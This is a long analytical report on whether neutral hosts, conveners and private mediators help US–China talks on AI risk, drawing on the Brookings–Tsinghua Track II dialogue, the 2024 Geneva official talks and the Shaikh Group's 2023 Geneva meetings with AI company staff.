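# Neutral hosts and third-party conveners in US–China talks on AI risk

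## Why the host of US–China AI talks might matter

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people from the two countries have met since 2019 to discuss the dangers. Most of those meetings brought together scientists, former officials and think-tank staff. Government officials held a first formal round of AI talks on neutral ground in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but no second round followed. The two governments reached their agreements elsewhere. In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to open a new government dialogue on AI. In September 2026, the two sides agreed on a direct line for warnings of serious AI incidents.

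The agreements came from leaders' meetings, while the Geneva meeting was a single day of talks. This seems to count against neutral ground, but the two may be connected. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, wrote in its newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) that the 2024 Geneva meeting produced the nuclear agreement later that year. If so, officials did the slow preparatory work on neutral ground before their presidents made the agreement at a summit; otherwise, the Geneva meeting led to no agreement. It is harder to establish whether Switzerland had anything to do with either outcome.

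### Hosts, conveners, mediators and tracks

A host is the country or institution where a meeting takes place, as Switzerland was in May 2024. A convener invites the participants and shapes the agenda, but doesn't have to provide the venue. For example, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Those dialogues have met in both England and Beijing. A mediator goes further, carrying proposals between the parties or suggesting wording both could accept. Pakistan came close to that role in 1971, when it passed messages between Richard Nixon's White House and Zhou Enlai before Henry Kissinger's secret flight to Beijing.

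In practice, one body can fill more than one role, and a mediator can share the hosting with one of the sides. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation organisation based in Geneva, co-hosted four meetings of Chinese and European experts with Tsinghua University in 2024 and 2025, according to *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

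A neutral host is one that both Washington and Beijing accept as not acting for the other. This acceptance matters more than legal status, and it can be hard for an American ally to gain. *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy*, published by Global Times in March 2025, describes Washington as coercing its allies into a blockade on chips. Readers of that newspaper are less likely to see a government that has joined the chip controls as neutral, even if it follows diplomatic protocol correctly.

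Diplomats also sort meetings by who attends. Track I means official talks between governments, such as the Geneva round. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) defines Track 1.5 talks as unofficial talks that include some government officials. The officials attend in a private capacity. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, ran Track 1.5 talks on nuclear strategy with a Chinese partner for more than a decade. Track II talks exclude serving officials. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines Track II as unofficial dialogue between non-state actors that aims to build relationships and solve problems. The longest-running Track II dialogue on AI is between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United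 States"; Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 rounds since October 2019.

Most contact takes place through unofficial dialogues. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues devoted to AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two dealt mainly with the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most participants were foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer scientists and people from companies. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Concordia AI had counted 12 Track II dialogues by September 2026, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of meeting. Still, unofficial contact continued through the two years in which the governments held no formal talks on AI risk.

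### The containment suspicion

The Chinese charge of containment is that American policy, including talk of AI safety, aims to hold back China's development. US chip controls are the strongest evidence for it. Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University, described their history in an August 2026 interview with Guancha, *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* ("What difficulties does China face in competing with the US on AI?"). In her account, the first Trump administration targeted individual companies such as Huawei, while the Biden administration asked what limits AI capability and placed controls along the whole supply chain. It restricted advanced computing chips and chipmaking in 2022, then added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment and software in 2024. Cai said the target had become the entire process by which China acquires frontier AI, rather than a single product.

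Researchers would not call export controls AI safety, but the two are confused partly because American officials justify the controls by national security. Another reason is that the Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety (preventing accidents and misuse) and AI security (protecting systems from attack), as *The State of AI Safety in China* explains. In August 2026, the overseas edition of the party newspaper, People's Daily, published *在AI领域筑墙设垒，美国困住的是谁？* ("By building walls in AI, whom is the US trapping?"). The article opens with the US telecoms regulator's decision to keep new models of foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots off the American market, and says the reason was once again a "so-called" national security risk. Kimmel describes another recent piece in Chinese state media that explicitly accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

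Some participants in the dialogues make a milder version of this argument. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that Washington's focus has shifted from ethical risks and algorithmic harms to strategic competition and technological control. Xiao does not call American safety talk a pretext, but argues that the language of safety, though still in use, has fused with that of national security.

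Chinese suspicion extends to Americans who want to slow AI down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow their rate of advance, while the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium on the ground that the United States would lose its edge over China. Chinese experts interviewed for the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) thought both positions were meant to contain China. Two days later, People's Daily Online carried a Global Times commentary, *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026), arguing that the two countries must work together because no country can handle the risks alone.

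Chinese officials and scholars often criticize the United States while remaining open to working with it on AI. In April 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, urged Washington to stop its "technological coercion" (China Daily, 2026), and three weeks later Beijing agreed to the new dialogue. In June Lu Chuanying of Tongji University told People's Daily Online, in an article reprinted by East View Press, that American lobbying groups were running smear campaigns against Chinese AI to promote decoupling. The same month Lu contributed an essay to the Tsinghua collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, which offers ideas for constructive relations between the two countries on AI. A hostile article in the Chinese press is therefore weak evidence of whether Beijing will talk. In judging a venue, it matters more whether complaints about containment take over the meeting.

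Cai has also said what would make talks acceptable, as summarised in Concordia AI's May 2026 newsletter. Under her conditions, China would exchange methods for testing models and reporting incidents on a reciprocal basis, but would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. The agenda should keep to high-risk matters, so that AI security does not become an excuse for restricting civilian models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Governance should also not be restricted to a few technological powers. These conditions largely concern who writes the agenda and who gets invited, which a convener can affect, unlike the chip controls.

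### What neutral ground could change

Most of the advice on choosing a site comes from practitioners. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), written for organisers of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, gives four criteria for a location. They come from a handbook by Peter Jones, who has run many Track II meetings. The location should offer chances to socialise over meals and excursions, be easy to reach (including getting a visa), be comfortable, and be neutral, meaning that neither side appears to hold more symbolic control there. The paper names Singapore and Switzerland as countries with fairly good relations with both powers.

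Guest and colleagues write that neutral ground might make people more able or willing to attend and more comfortable speaking freely. Their caution is warranted, because Jones drew this list of benefits from his own experience, his handbook deals mainly with violent conflict, and Guest and colleagues did not compare similar meetings at different sites. They also warn that parts of their advice may not apply to talks between governments. The list is a good guide to what organisers believe, and the mechanisms behind it are plausible, but it is weak evidence that neutrality works.

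Americans who discuss AI risk with Chinese counterparts can look to colleagues as if they are helping an adversary, and Chinese scientists face the same risk. Guest and colleagues worry that this could harm participants' careers and credibility. The Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain from 1957 to discuss nuclear arms, are a precedent. The Johnson administration avoided contact with them because it feared being accused of dealing with communist stooges. A trip to Singapore for a meeting with participants from several countries is easier to explain to an employer or a ministry than a trip to the rival's capital.

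The convener, who may be based in a different country from the host, controls the agenda and the guest list. A neutral or joint convener could address Cai's objection to American-made frameworks by having Chinese participants write the agenda from the start. Including third countries is more complicated. Guest and colleagues note that of the ten countries that produce the most AI research, only India is neither the United States, nor China, nor a clear American ally. Inviting the best foreign experts can therefore tilt a meeting against China, while inviting people from neutral or China-friendly states may reduce its expertise. The convener has even less control in official talks, because each government picks its own delegation.

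Meeting under another party's auspices also gives governments deniability. They can let their experts try out an idea and disown it if it goes badly. Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, and suggest that organisers consider keeping some names from the public. They do not think organisers could, or should, hide the names from the two governments, so the protection is against exposure to newspapers and legislators. The drawback is that nobody can hold unnamed speakers to what they say.

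Visas and security can determine who attends. Visa trouble kept some scientists away from Pugwash meetings. A delegation working in the other side's capital also has to assume that local intelligence services are interested in its papers and phones. If the talks are held in a third country, the rival government cannot refuse the delegation entry and has fewer opportunities to eavesdrop, though spying is possible in any city.

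Finally, the choice of host might affect appearances, since the side that travels to the other's capital can look like the petitioner. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker who took part on the American side recalls that the Biden administration pushed hard to put AI before the leaders, and that Beijing was at first unreceptive because it resented the export controls. A neutral site partly hides which side is keener to talk, because both delegations travel and neither hosts the other. But governments can take turns hosting instead. Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, and China had already confirmed a return visit by Xi in the autumn.

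### The case against

Hosts such as Switzerland and Singapore have no control over the policies that cause the suspicion, including US chip export licensing and the blacklisting of Chinese robots. Some in Washington want more of this pressure while the talks go on. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (Council on Foreign Relations), McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends a narrow dialogue alongside maximum pressure through export controls. If the US government follows that advice, China's complaint about pressure will be accurate wherever the talks are held.

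Chinese participants describe the obstacle in much the same way. In a September 2026 article that CISS published in Chinese, Xiao writes that the main barrier is more political than technical, since experts have already discussed many of the problems in unofficial meetings. She asks for a minimum of mutual trust and, in practice, for no new round of sanctions or technology restrictions before the talks, though Washington decides when to announce sanctions.

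The failed dialogues Kimmel lists also suggest that the venue matters little, because a better one would have saved none of them. China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then House Speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022. Earlier pullbacks followed the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the collision of an American EP-3 aircraft with a Chinese jet. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. The venue also doesn't explain why Beijing became more open to AI talks under Biden. The American in the ChinaTalk conversation thinks Chinese leaders saw the world looking to the two powers for leadership and found little downside in taking part.

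This argument is strong against the claim that a neutral host can remove the suspicion, but weaker against the more modest claim that a good host or convener lets people talk usefully despite it. Brookings (2026) says that mutual interest, rather than mutual trust, sustained its dialogue with Tsinghua. Such meetings still require a place where both sides are willing to go.

### Helsinki, Vienna and Pugwash

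The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) show both the uses and the limits of neutral sites. American and Soviet delegations opened the talks in Helsinki in November 1969 and alternated between Helsinki and Vienna, both capitals of neutral states, for two and a half years. The delegations did long, technical work there, but when they reached a deadlock, Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, broke it in May 1971 through a private channel in Washington. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the agreements in Moscow a year later.

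Geneva and Lima loosely resemble the SALT process, in that officials met on neutral ground and leaders settled the matter at a summit. But the SALT delegations met for months at a time over several rounds, while the AI delegations met for a day. SALT does show that a neutral site can matter even if nothing is signed during the talks there, so counting agreements by city would have understated the importance of Helsinki and Vienna.

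The Pugwash conferences suggest that a neutral location does not help much if one side distrusts the funder. The organisers presented the conferences as meetings of scientists, above politics, but some people thought them too friendly to communism and others too hostile. Much of the money came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism, and Guest and colleagues report that the conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States as a result. They advise organisers to look for funders with no party affiliation or known position on the other country.

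### How to judge a meeting

A venue effect is a difference in attendance, agenda, candour or result that can be traced to where a meeting took place or who convened it. Five questions, asked of every case, bring out whether there was one:

1. Who came, and at what rank?
2. What was on the agenda, and who put it there?
3. Did complaints about containment persist, and did they crowd out the rest?
4. What did the participants agree on?
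5. What followed, in further meetings or in policy?

A good answer to any of these questions does not show that the venue deserves the credit. The most obvious alternative explanation is the state of US–China relations, since a thaw improves meetings everywhere. Another is the delegates' authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some stake in frontier AI, from the Commerce Department to the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models, let alone for diplomacy with China about their risks. China's ministries have a similar problem. Delegates from such systems may be unable to promise anything, wherever they meet, though the two presidents can make commitments.

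Preparation matters too, and the Geneva talks lacked it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also attribute the stall to the make-up of the delegations. The same two teams would probably have had the same problem in Beijing.

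The results of leaders' meetings also vary even when the setting is much the same, so a summit setting alone does not produce agreements on AI. The American and Chinese presidents met alongside the annual APEC summit of Pacific economies in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2023 meeting led to the Geneva talks and the 2024 meeting to the nuclear statement. In 2025, Xi spoke of good prospects for cooperation on AI, but the American side did not acknowledge that the subject had come up, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*.

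Selection is the hardest confounder to address when judging whether neutral hosts help. Governments tend to meet on neutral ground when relations are bad, because in good times they can visit each other. Neutral meetings would therefore show poorer results than summits even if every one of them had done some good. There are too few cases to correct for this statistically. The closest substitute is to compare meetings within a series that changes location but keeps its organisers and many of its participants, or meetings that the same two governments hold on neutral ground and at home within a few months.

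## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue since 2019

Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS run the dialogue jointly, without a mediator or a fixed meeting place. Because the organisers stayed the same while the city changed, the series is one of the better tests of whether the venue makes a difference.

### Founders and funders

The dialogue grew out of a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2019. In Brookings' webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian recalled that Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and the founding chair of CISS, about a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, name Fu and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, as the initiators.

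Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, explained the motive at the same webinar. Deep learning had produced startling successes such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and people in Washington and Beijing were talking about an arms race. Meserole and his colleagues worried that each country would build up because the other did, with almost no communication about their intentions. They also saw a reason to start with two countries, because they believed that norms on nuclear weapons had begun between the two superpowers and then spread to others.

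Some of the dialogue's funding came from a third country, Australia. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the funders were the Berggruen Institute, based in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, the Australian charity of the iron-ore magnate Andrew Forrest. Forrest said at the webinar that the dialogue began with a conversation he had with a senior leader late in the last decade, so he also claims a share in founding it. His stated cause is protecting civilians in war, which favours neither power. Australia is a close American ally, but that does not seem to have troubled the Chinese side. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) openly credits Minderoo's support, whereas Pugwash had much more trouble over Cyrus Eaton's money.

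### Munich, Bali, Venice, Dubai

Brookings has described the meeting places as neutral countries. Xiao and Zhu call them third countries, which is more accurate, since Germany and Italy both belong to NATO. The six most recent rounds were:

| Round | Date | Place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | First six glossary terms |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | 23 terms, a crisis simulation, the new official talks |
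| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | Catastrophic risks of advanced AI, disinformation |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | Terms for AI risks |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | Risk tiers, loss of control, non-state actors, AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control, non-state actors, nuclear and biological security |

The choice of venue had no obvious effect on the dialogue. More than 30 people attended each of the rounds in Bali, Venice and Dubai, and more than 40 attended the latest Munich round, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). The agenda moved from weapons towards the risks of frontier models, but this followed changes in the technology, and participants discussed much the same subjects in Dubai as in Munich three months later. Munich was probably chosen for practical reasons, since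 Brookings planned the February 2025 round for the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference, which already draws officials and experts from both countries. These comparisons rest largely on short notices written by one of the organisers, which would not mention a bad-tempered session.

Xiao and Zhu write that the teams kept to two dialogues a year even at the lowest point in relations, which fits the total of 14 rounds in a little over six years. During the pandemic they met online, and Meserole thought it helped greatly that the participants already knew one another from meeting in person. Xiao said at the webinar that the more sanctions Washington announced, the harder it became to hold a round. So the chip controls slowed the dialogue, wherever it met, but did not end it.

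### How a round works

For the first few years the organisers published nothing about the dialogue. They left time for dinners and side conversations, and before the early rounds each team circulated memos setting out its understanding of a topic. Meserole thought the memos on how AI systems fail were the most useful. If each side believes the other does not understand the dangers and will deploy military AI without safeguards, each has a reason to skip safeguards too. The memos showed both teams that their counterparts knew about the dangers, which weakened the argument for rushing.

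The teams also worked through scenarios, many of them designed by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. She began with simple hypotheticals, such as an AI-enabled conventional weapon going off by accident, and wrote them so that no one could tell which country was at fault. Later, at in-person meetings, the organisers put Americans and Chinese on the same team, which had to stop an AI error from escalating. The two sides took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider found that the differences showed what each side feared most.

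The glossary took longer. By early 2024 CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the teams had agreed on joint interpretations of 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). Xiao was encouraged that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had published a joint nuclear glossary in 2022 after ten years of discussion.

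Brookings and CISS each published their own definitions, which readers can compare, rather than a joint list. Brookings released its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) on 30 August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. CISS published its *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and then a first instalment on AI risks, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). For that instalment, the two sides had proposed 20 terms in Munich and each defined nine.

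Some of the American entries are very specific. One defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or liveable environment immediately unusable. Other entries show where the two sides still differ. Xiao and Zhu report that the teams could not agree on how to separate autonomy from intelligence. The American entry for "intelligent weapons" borrows a definition of intelligence as a kind of autonomous capability, which leaves little distinction between the two.

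The most recent publications are sets of essays, in which one participant writes a lead paper and members of both teams reply. In one set, Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases (initiation, action, effect and response) and compares ways of deciding which dangers to govern first. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who leads the American delegation, replied with a list of measures, including a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Sun Chenghao of CISS objected that human control often amounts to a formal sign-off with little real chance to intervene. The exchange was sharper than those in most joint statements, and neither side had to sign the other's text.

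### Why it lasted without a neutral convener

Brookings and CISS jointly decide the venue, topics, format and participants, and each sends summary reports to its own government. This arrangement answers much of Cai Cuihong's objection to frameworks defined by the United States alone, because the Chinese team is responsible for half of the work. Xiao can therefore publicly criticize Washington for viewing AI governance through the lens of containment, as she does in the English edition of the CISS collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), and still run the dialogue.

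Ryan Hass and David Edelman, two of the American participants, gave their own explanation in Brookings' *From Geneva* (July 2026), after Edelman and Xiao had appeared together at a UN conference in Geneva. Edelman credited mutual interest rather than trust. Xiao and Meserole both said at the webinar that the dialogue had built trust, but they were talking about trust among a few dozen experts who have known one another for years, which can grow while trust between governments declines.

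Hass added that progress was "very jagged", with some rounds seeming to achieve nothing before the dialogue suddenly became more productive. In 2022 the dialogue had little published work to show for three years of meetings, and an organiser whose funder wanted results every year might well have given up.

Other US–China dialogues suggest that joint ownership matters more than where the talks are held. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their Track II dialogue in Beijing in October 2025. The topics included semiconductors, and the two sides still produced a joint text, the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that dialogues between the two countries last when meetings are regular, the scope is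 narrow and both sides see value in them. The Brookings–CISS dialogue meets all three conditions. It also relied on third countries and Australian money, so it shows that two partners can do without a neutral convener, but is weaker evidence on whether they could do without any outside help.

### Did it prepare the ground for official talks?

The best case for the dialogue's influence concerns nuclear weapons. In spring 2024, Brookings reported that the two teams had reached a common understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed nearly the same principle in Lima that November. At the webinar two months later, Kahl said the participants were proud of this, and Forrest attributed the progress to the glossary.

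The order of events is consistent with the dialogue having influenced policy, but on the American side the idea probably passed from the government to the dialogue. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 had already promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Kahl was then the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. If the dialogue made a difference, it was by making the principle familiar in Beijing. CISS could do this through its reports to government departments and through the official observers whom both institutions invited. But none of the participants' accounts identifies a Chinese official who changed position as a result.

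Similarly, Brookings and CISS cannot claim all the credit for the first official talks, in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for those talks. But participants in a different Track II series make much the same claim for such dialogues in general. One told DefenseScoop, in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), that without Track II, AI would probably not have been among the results of the 2023 Biden–Xi summit, because experts first had to make officials comfortable with such a complicated subject. This is plausible, and the same participant described debriefing former colleagues over a beer.

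The Geneva meeting did not go well, despite whatever the experts had passed on. Hass himself calls it "shambolic". A month later, in Bali, the dialogue's participants recommended that the governments focus on shared concerns and involve more technical people, but no second round followed.

A more recent parallel concerns non-state actors. The teams ran an exercise on the subject in Dubai, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). In early 2026, Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* proposed common safety guidelines for models, exchanges of information about people who try to misuse them, and an AI hotline. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models, according to MacCarthy and Schonander,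 and in September the governments agreed on the incident channel. The experts may have given officials ready-made ideas, but the officials' alarm came from Anthropic's decision in April to restrict its Claude Mythos model because of its hacking ability. MacCarthy and Schonander describe that decision as the event that changed the Trump administration's approach.

Better records might settle some of this, but the Track II format makes them hard to get. Edelman says governments have "total deniability" about what such a dialogue produces. Officials can borrow an idea without saying where they found it, so even a successful dialogue may leave no proof of its influence.

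### The already willing

Sceptics complain that Track II gathers people who already want to talk, and that former officials cannot bind anyone. The first complaint has some merit here, because Brookings has kept its team consistent and CISS draws on a standing pool of 20 to 30 experts. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024), Sun made a related argument that the official talks would benefit from more voices. But the Brookings–Tsinghua participants are not all obvious advocates of talks. The Chinese list for 2024 includes two retired senior colonels and mentions other important members who preferred not to be named.

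Edelman concedes the second complaint, saying that participants are not the government and cannot claim better access than official diplomats. But they have more time, he says. People in office cannot sit through a hundred hours of dialogue or write a 50-page study of every question, so they depend on outsiders for ideas. Xiao argues that when governments are not ready to discuss a subject, scholars should prepare it for them. Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, an outside commentator, agreed in China-US Focus in June 2024, writing that engagement led by non-governmental organisations would do more for security than official meetings because the two governments wanted such different things.

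This answers the complaint about authority well, since nobody expects a study group to sign treaties, but it is less convincing on the complaint about willing participants. At the webinar, after more than five years of dialogue, Schneider noted that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable public statements from China. The people who could have issued those statements were in the Chinese military, and the Chinese experts in the dialogue could only report back.

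IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that participants in such talks could disclose capabilities that their governments want to keep secret. The former American official in the Thailand talks assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect intelligence. The official did not mind, because a Chinese intelligence report would get the message to Beijing faster.

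## Private mediators and the Geneva meetings of 2023

Most participants in the Brookings and CISS rounds were scholars and former officials. In 2023 a private mediator instead brought employees of three North American AI companies to Geneva to meet Chinese experts.

The Financial Times first reported, on 11 January 2024, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, had sent people to two meetings, in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that usually works on conflicts in the Middle East and North Africa, had arranged both. Other outlets retold the story, among them Il Sole 24 Ore in *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, Firstpost in *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024) and Asia Business Daily in *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China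 AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. They all drew on the Financial Times article, so they do not corroborate it. The newspaper relied on several unnamed people who knew about the talks, and only the mediator and the Chinese embassy in London commented on the record.

### Who came and who knew

The companies sent scientists and policy experts. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. Press accounts do not identify those other institutions or the part of Tsinghua that took part, which affects how much the meetings could have mattered in Beijing. Tsinghua's CISS does commissioned research for the foreign, science and finance ministries, so its experts can reach officials easily. An engineer from a Tsinghua laboratory might have no access to them.

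ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, according to Firstpost, and Google DeepMind received a briefing on the talks but did not attend. Firstpost gives no reasons, so the Chinese companies may have refused or may not have been invited. Their absence was awkward because the participants discussed misinformation and threats to social cohesion, and ByteDance and Tencent own some of the world's largest social platforms, including TikTok and WeChat. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that industry groups either bring Chinese companies into existing dialogues or set up separate ones with them. It singles out content provenance, or tracing where a text, image or video came from.

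Three governments apparently knew about the meetings. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, a negotiator who attended said the organisers had first briefed officials from the White House, Britain and China. Firstpost describes this as "support" from all three, but the other accounts do not confirm that much stronger claim, and a government can allow a private meeting without endorsing it.

The embassy said that China supports efforts to discuss AI governance and to develop standards based on broad consensus. That comment is too general to settle how the embassy viewed the meetings. However, the quoted words contain no complaint about American companies or export controls, even though the chip controls were already in force. This is slight evidence that the embassy did not see the meetings as an attempt at containment.

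Only an outline of the rest of the agenda is public: the risks of the technology, investment in safety research, technical cooperation and policy proposals. The press accounts do not mention any agreed text or specific disagreement.

### What the participants said came of it

One attendee told the Financial Times that nobody could set international standards on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) without agreement among "this set of actors", and that others would be easier to bring along if they agreed. The argument was more convincing for the American side than for the Chinese, because OpenAI and Anthropic could apply a standard to their own models, while academics from Tsinghua could not apply one to Baidu's.

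The participants also said the talks had contributed to the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July 2023 and to Britain's AI summit that November. The Council met on 18 July, so any ideas from a meeting earlier that month would have had to reach New York within days. Anthropic did not need the Geneva talks to be heard at the Council, because Jack Clark, one of its founders, addressed it in person.

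The claim about the British summit is more plausible. British officials knew about the talks while preparing the event at Bletchley Park, and both the United States and China signed the resulting declaration, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. But the companies could talk to the British government directly, and Beijing sent its own delegation. A good case for crediting the Geneva meetings would include at least a phrase or proposal that started there, and the participants offered none in the published accounts.

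The unnamed participants described the subjects they discussed in Geneva, but not whether anyone had changed position. It would help to know whether anyone said something new, because a confidential meeting is worth holding when people go beyond what their institutions have already published. Anyone can compare published documents without a mediator, as Siddiqui and colleagues did when they looked for common ground in more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries.

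A negotiator said more talks would follow, on scientific and technical proposals for aligning AI systems with the legal codes, norms and values of each society. That wording would have suited Beijing, since it lets China set the rules for Chinese systems. There is little public record of any later talks. This is weaker evidence that the series lapsed than it would be for most dialogues, because the first two meetings were just as quiet until somebody spoke to a newspaper.

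### What a mediator adds

Brookings and CISS issue their own invitations. In other unofficial dialogues, an outside team convenes the participants and runs the discussion, an approach the Middle East Institute's *Track II Dialogues* describes in talks on Middle East conflicts. The Shaikh Group brought this approach to talks on AI.

Company staff have particular reasons to want an outside mediator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere compete with one another, so none was well placed to invite the other two to a private meeting with Chinese state institutions. A mediator can approach each one separately and find out who would refuse before anyone has to refuse in public.

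The Shaikh Group also had little history in the AI debate for either side to object to. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, had worked at the United Nations and on mediation concerning Syria, the Gulf and Iran, according to the Bradford Literature Festival's *Salman Shaikh*. He had also directed the Brookings centre in Doha, which a suspicious Chinese official might have held against him, although Tsinghua was already working with Brookings. The group had neither the positions that a think tank publishing on China policy has to defend nor a government's export controls.

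Shaikh said the main aim of the meetings was to underline the vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities that come with the wide deployment of AI models (quoted in Cohen 2024, *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*). This broad description, which included opportunities as well as risks, made it harder to portray the meetings as an effort to slow China down.

A mediator can also help with the agenda before the parties meet by privately asking each side for its list of items. In September 2026 Xiao Qian complained in a CISS article that Beijing had yet to state publicly what it wanted from the renewed official dialogue, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed items. The mediator can also try to match the delegations, which the two governments failed to do for their own talks in Geneva in May 2024. The Shaikh Group's delegations were also mismatched,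 with company staff on one side and people from state-backed institutions on the other.

Private mediators may have been more useful in 2023 than they are now, because American laboratories then needed someone who knew whom to contact in China. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a group of internationally connected Chinese experts built the China AI Safety and Development Association after the Bletchley summit, which could discuss frontier risks with foreigners. American laboratories now have an obvious organization to contact.

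The setting plausibly increased attendance, probably more because of the convener than the city. Both meetings took place in Geneva under the same organiser, so there is no meeting elsewhere to compare them with. The timing may also have helped. In the month of the first meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust, so they were unusually willing to join safety initiatives of any kind.

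### What a mediator lacks

Experience in mediating between hostile parties is little help in judging whether a proposed test for a dangerous model would work. A mediator from outside the field has to rely on the participants for that. In Geneva, the participants included companies that had products to sell and an interest in influencing regulation. A convener without technical staff would struggle to notice when a company was presenting its commercial interest as a safety principle. The Shaikh Group may have hired technical advisers, but the press accounts do not mention any.

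Like the participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, those in Geneva could not commit their governments. The company staff had one advantage over retired officials because their employers could change how they tested or released models without waiting for a treaty. None of the accounts describes a company that did so because of the talks.

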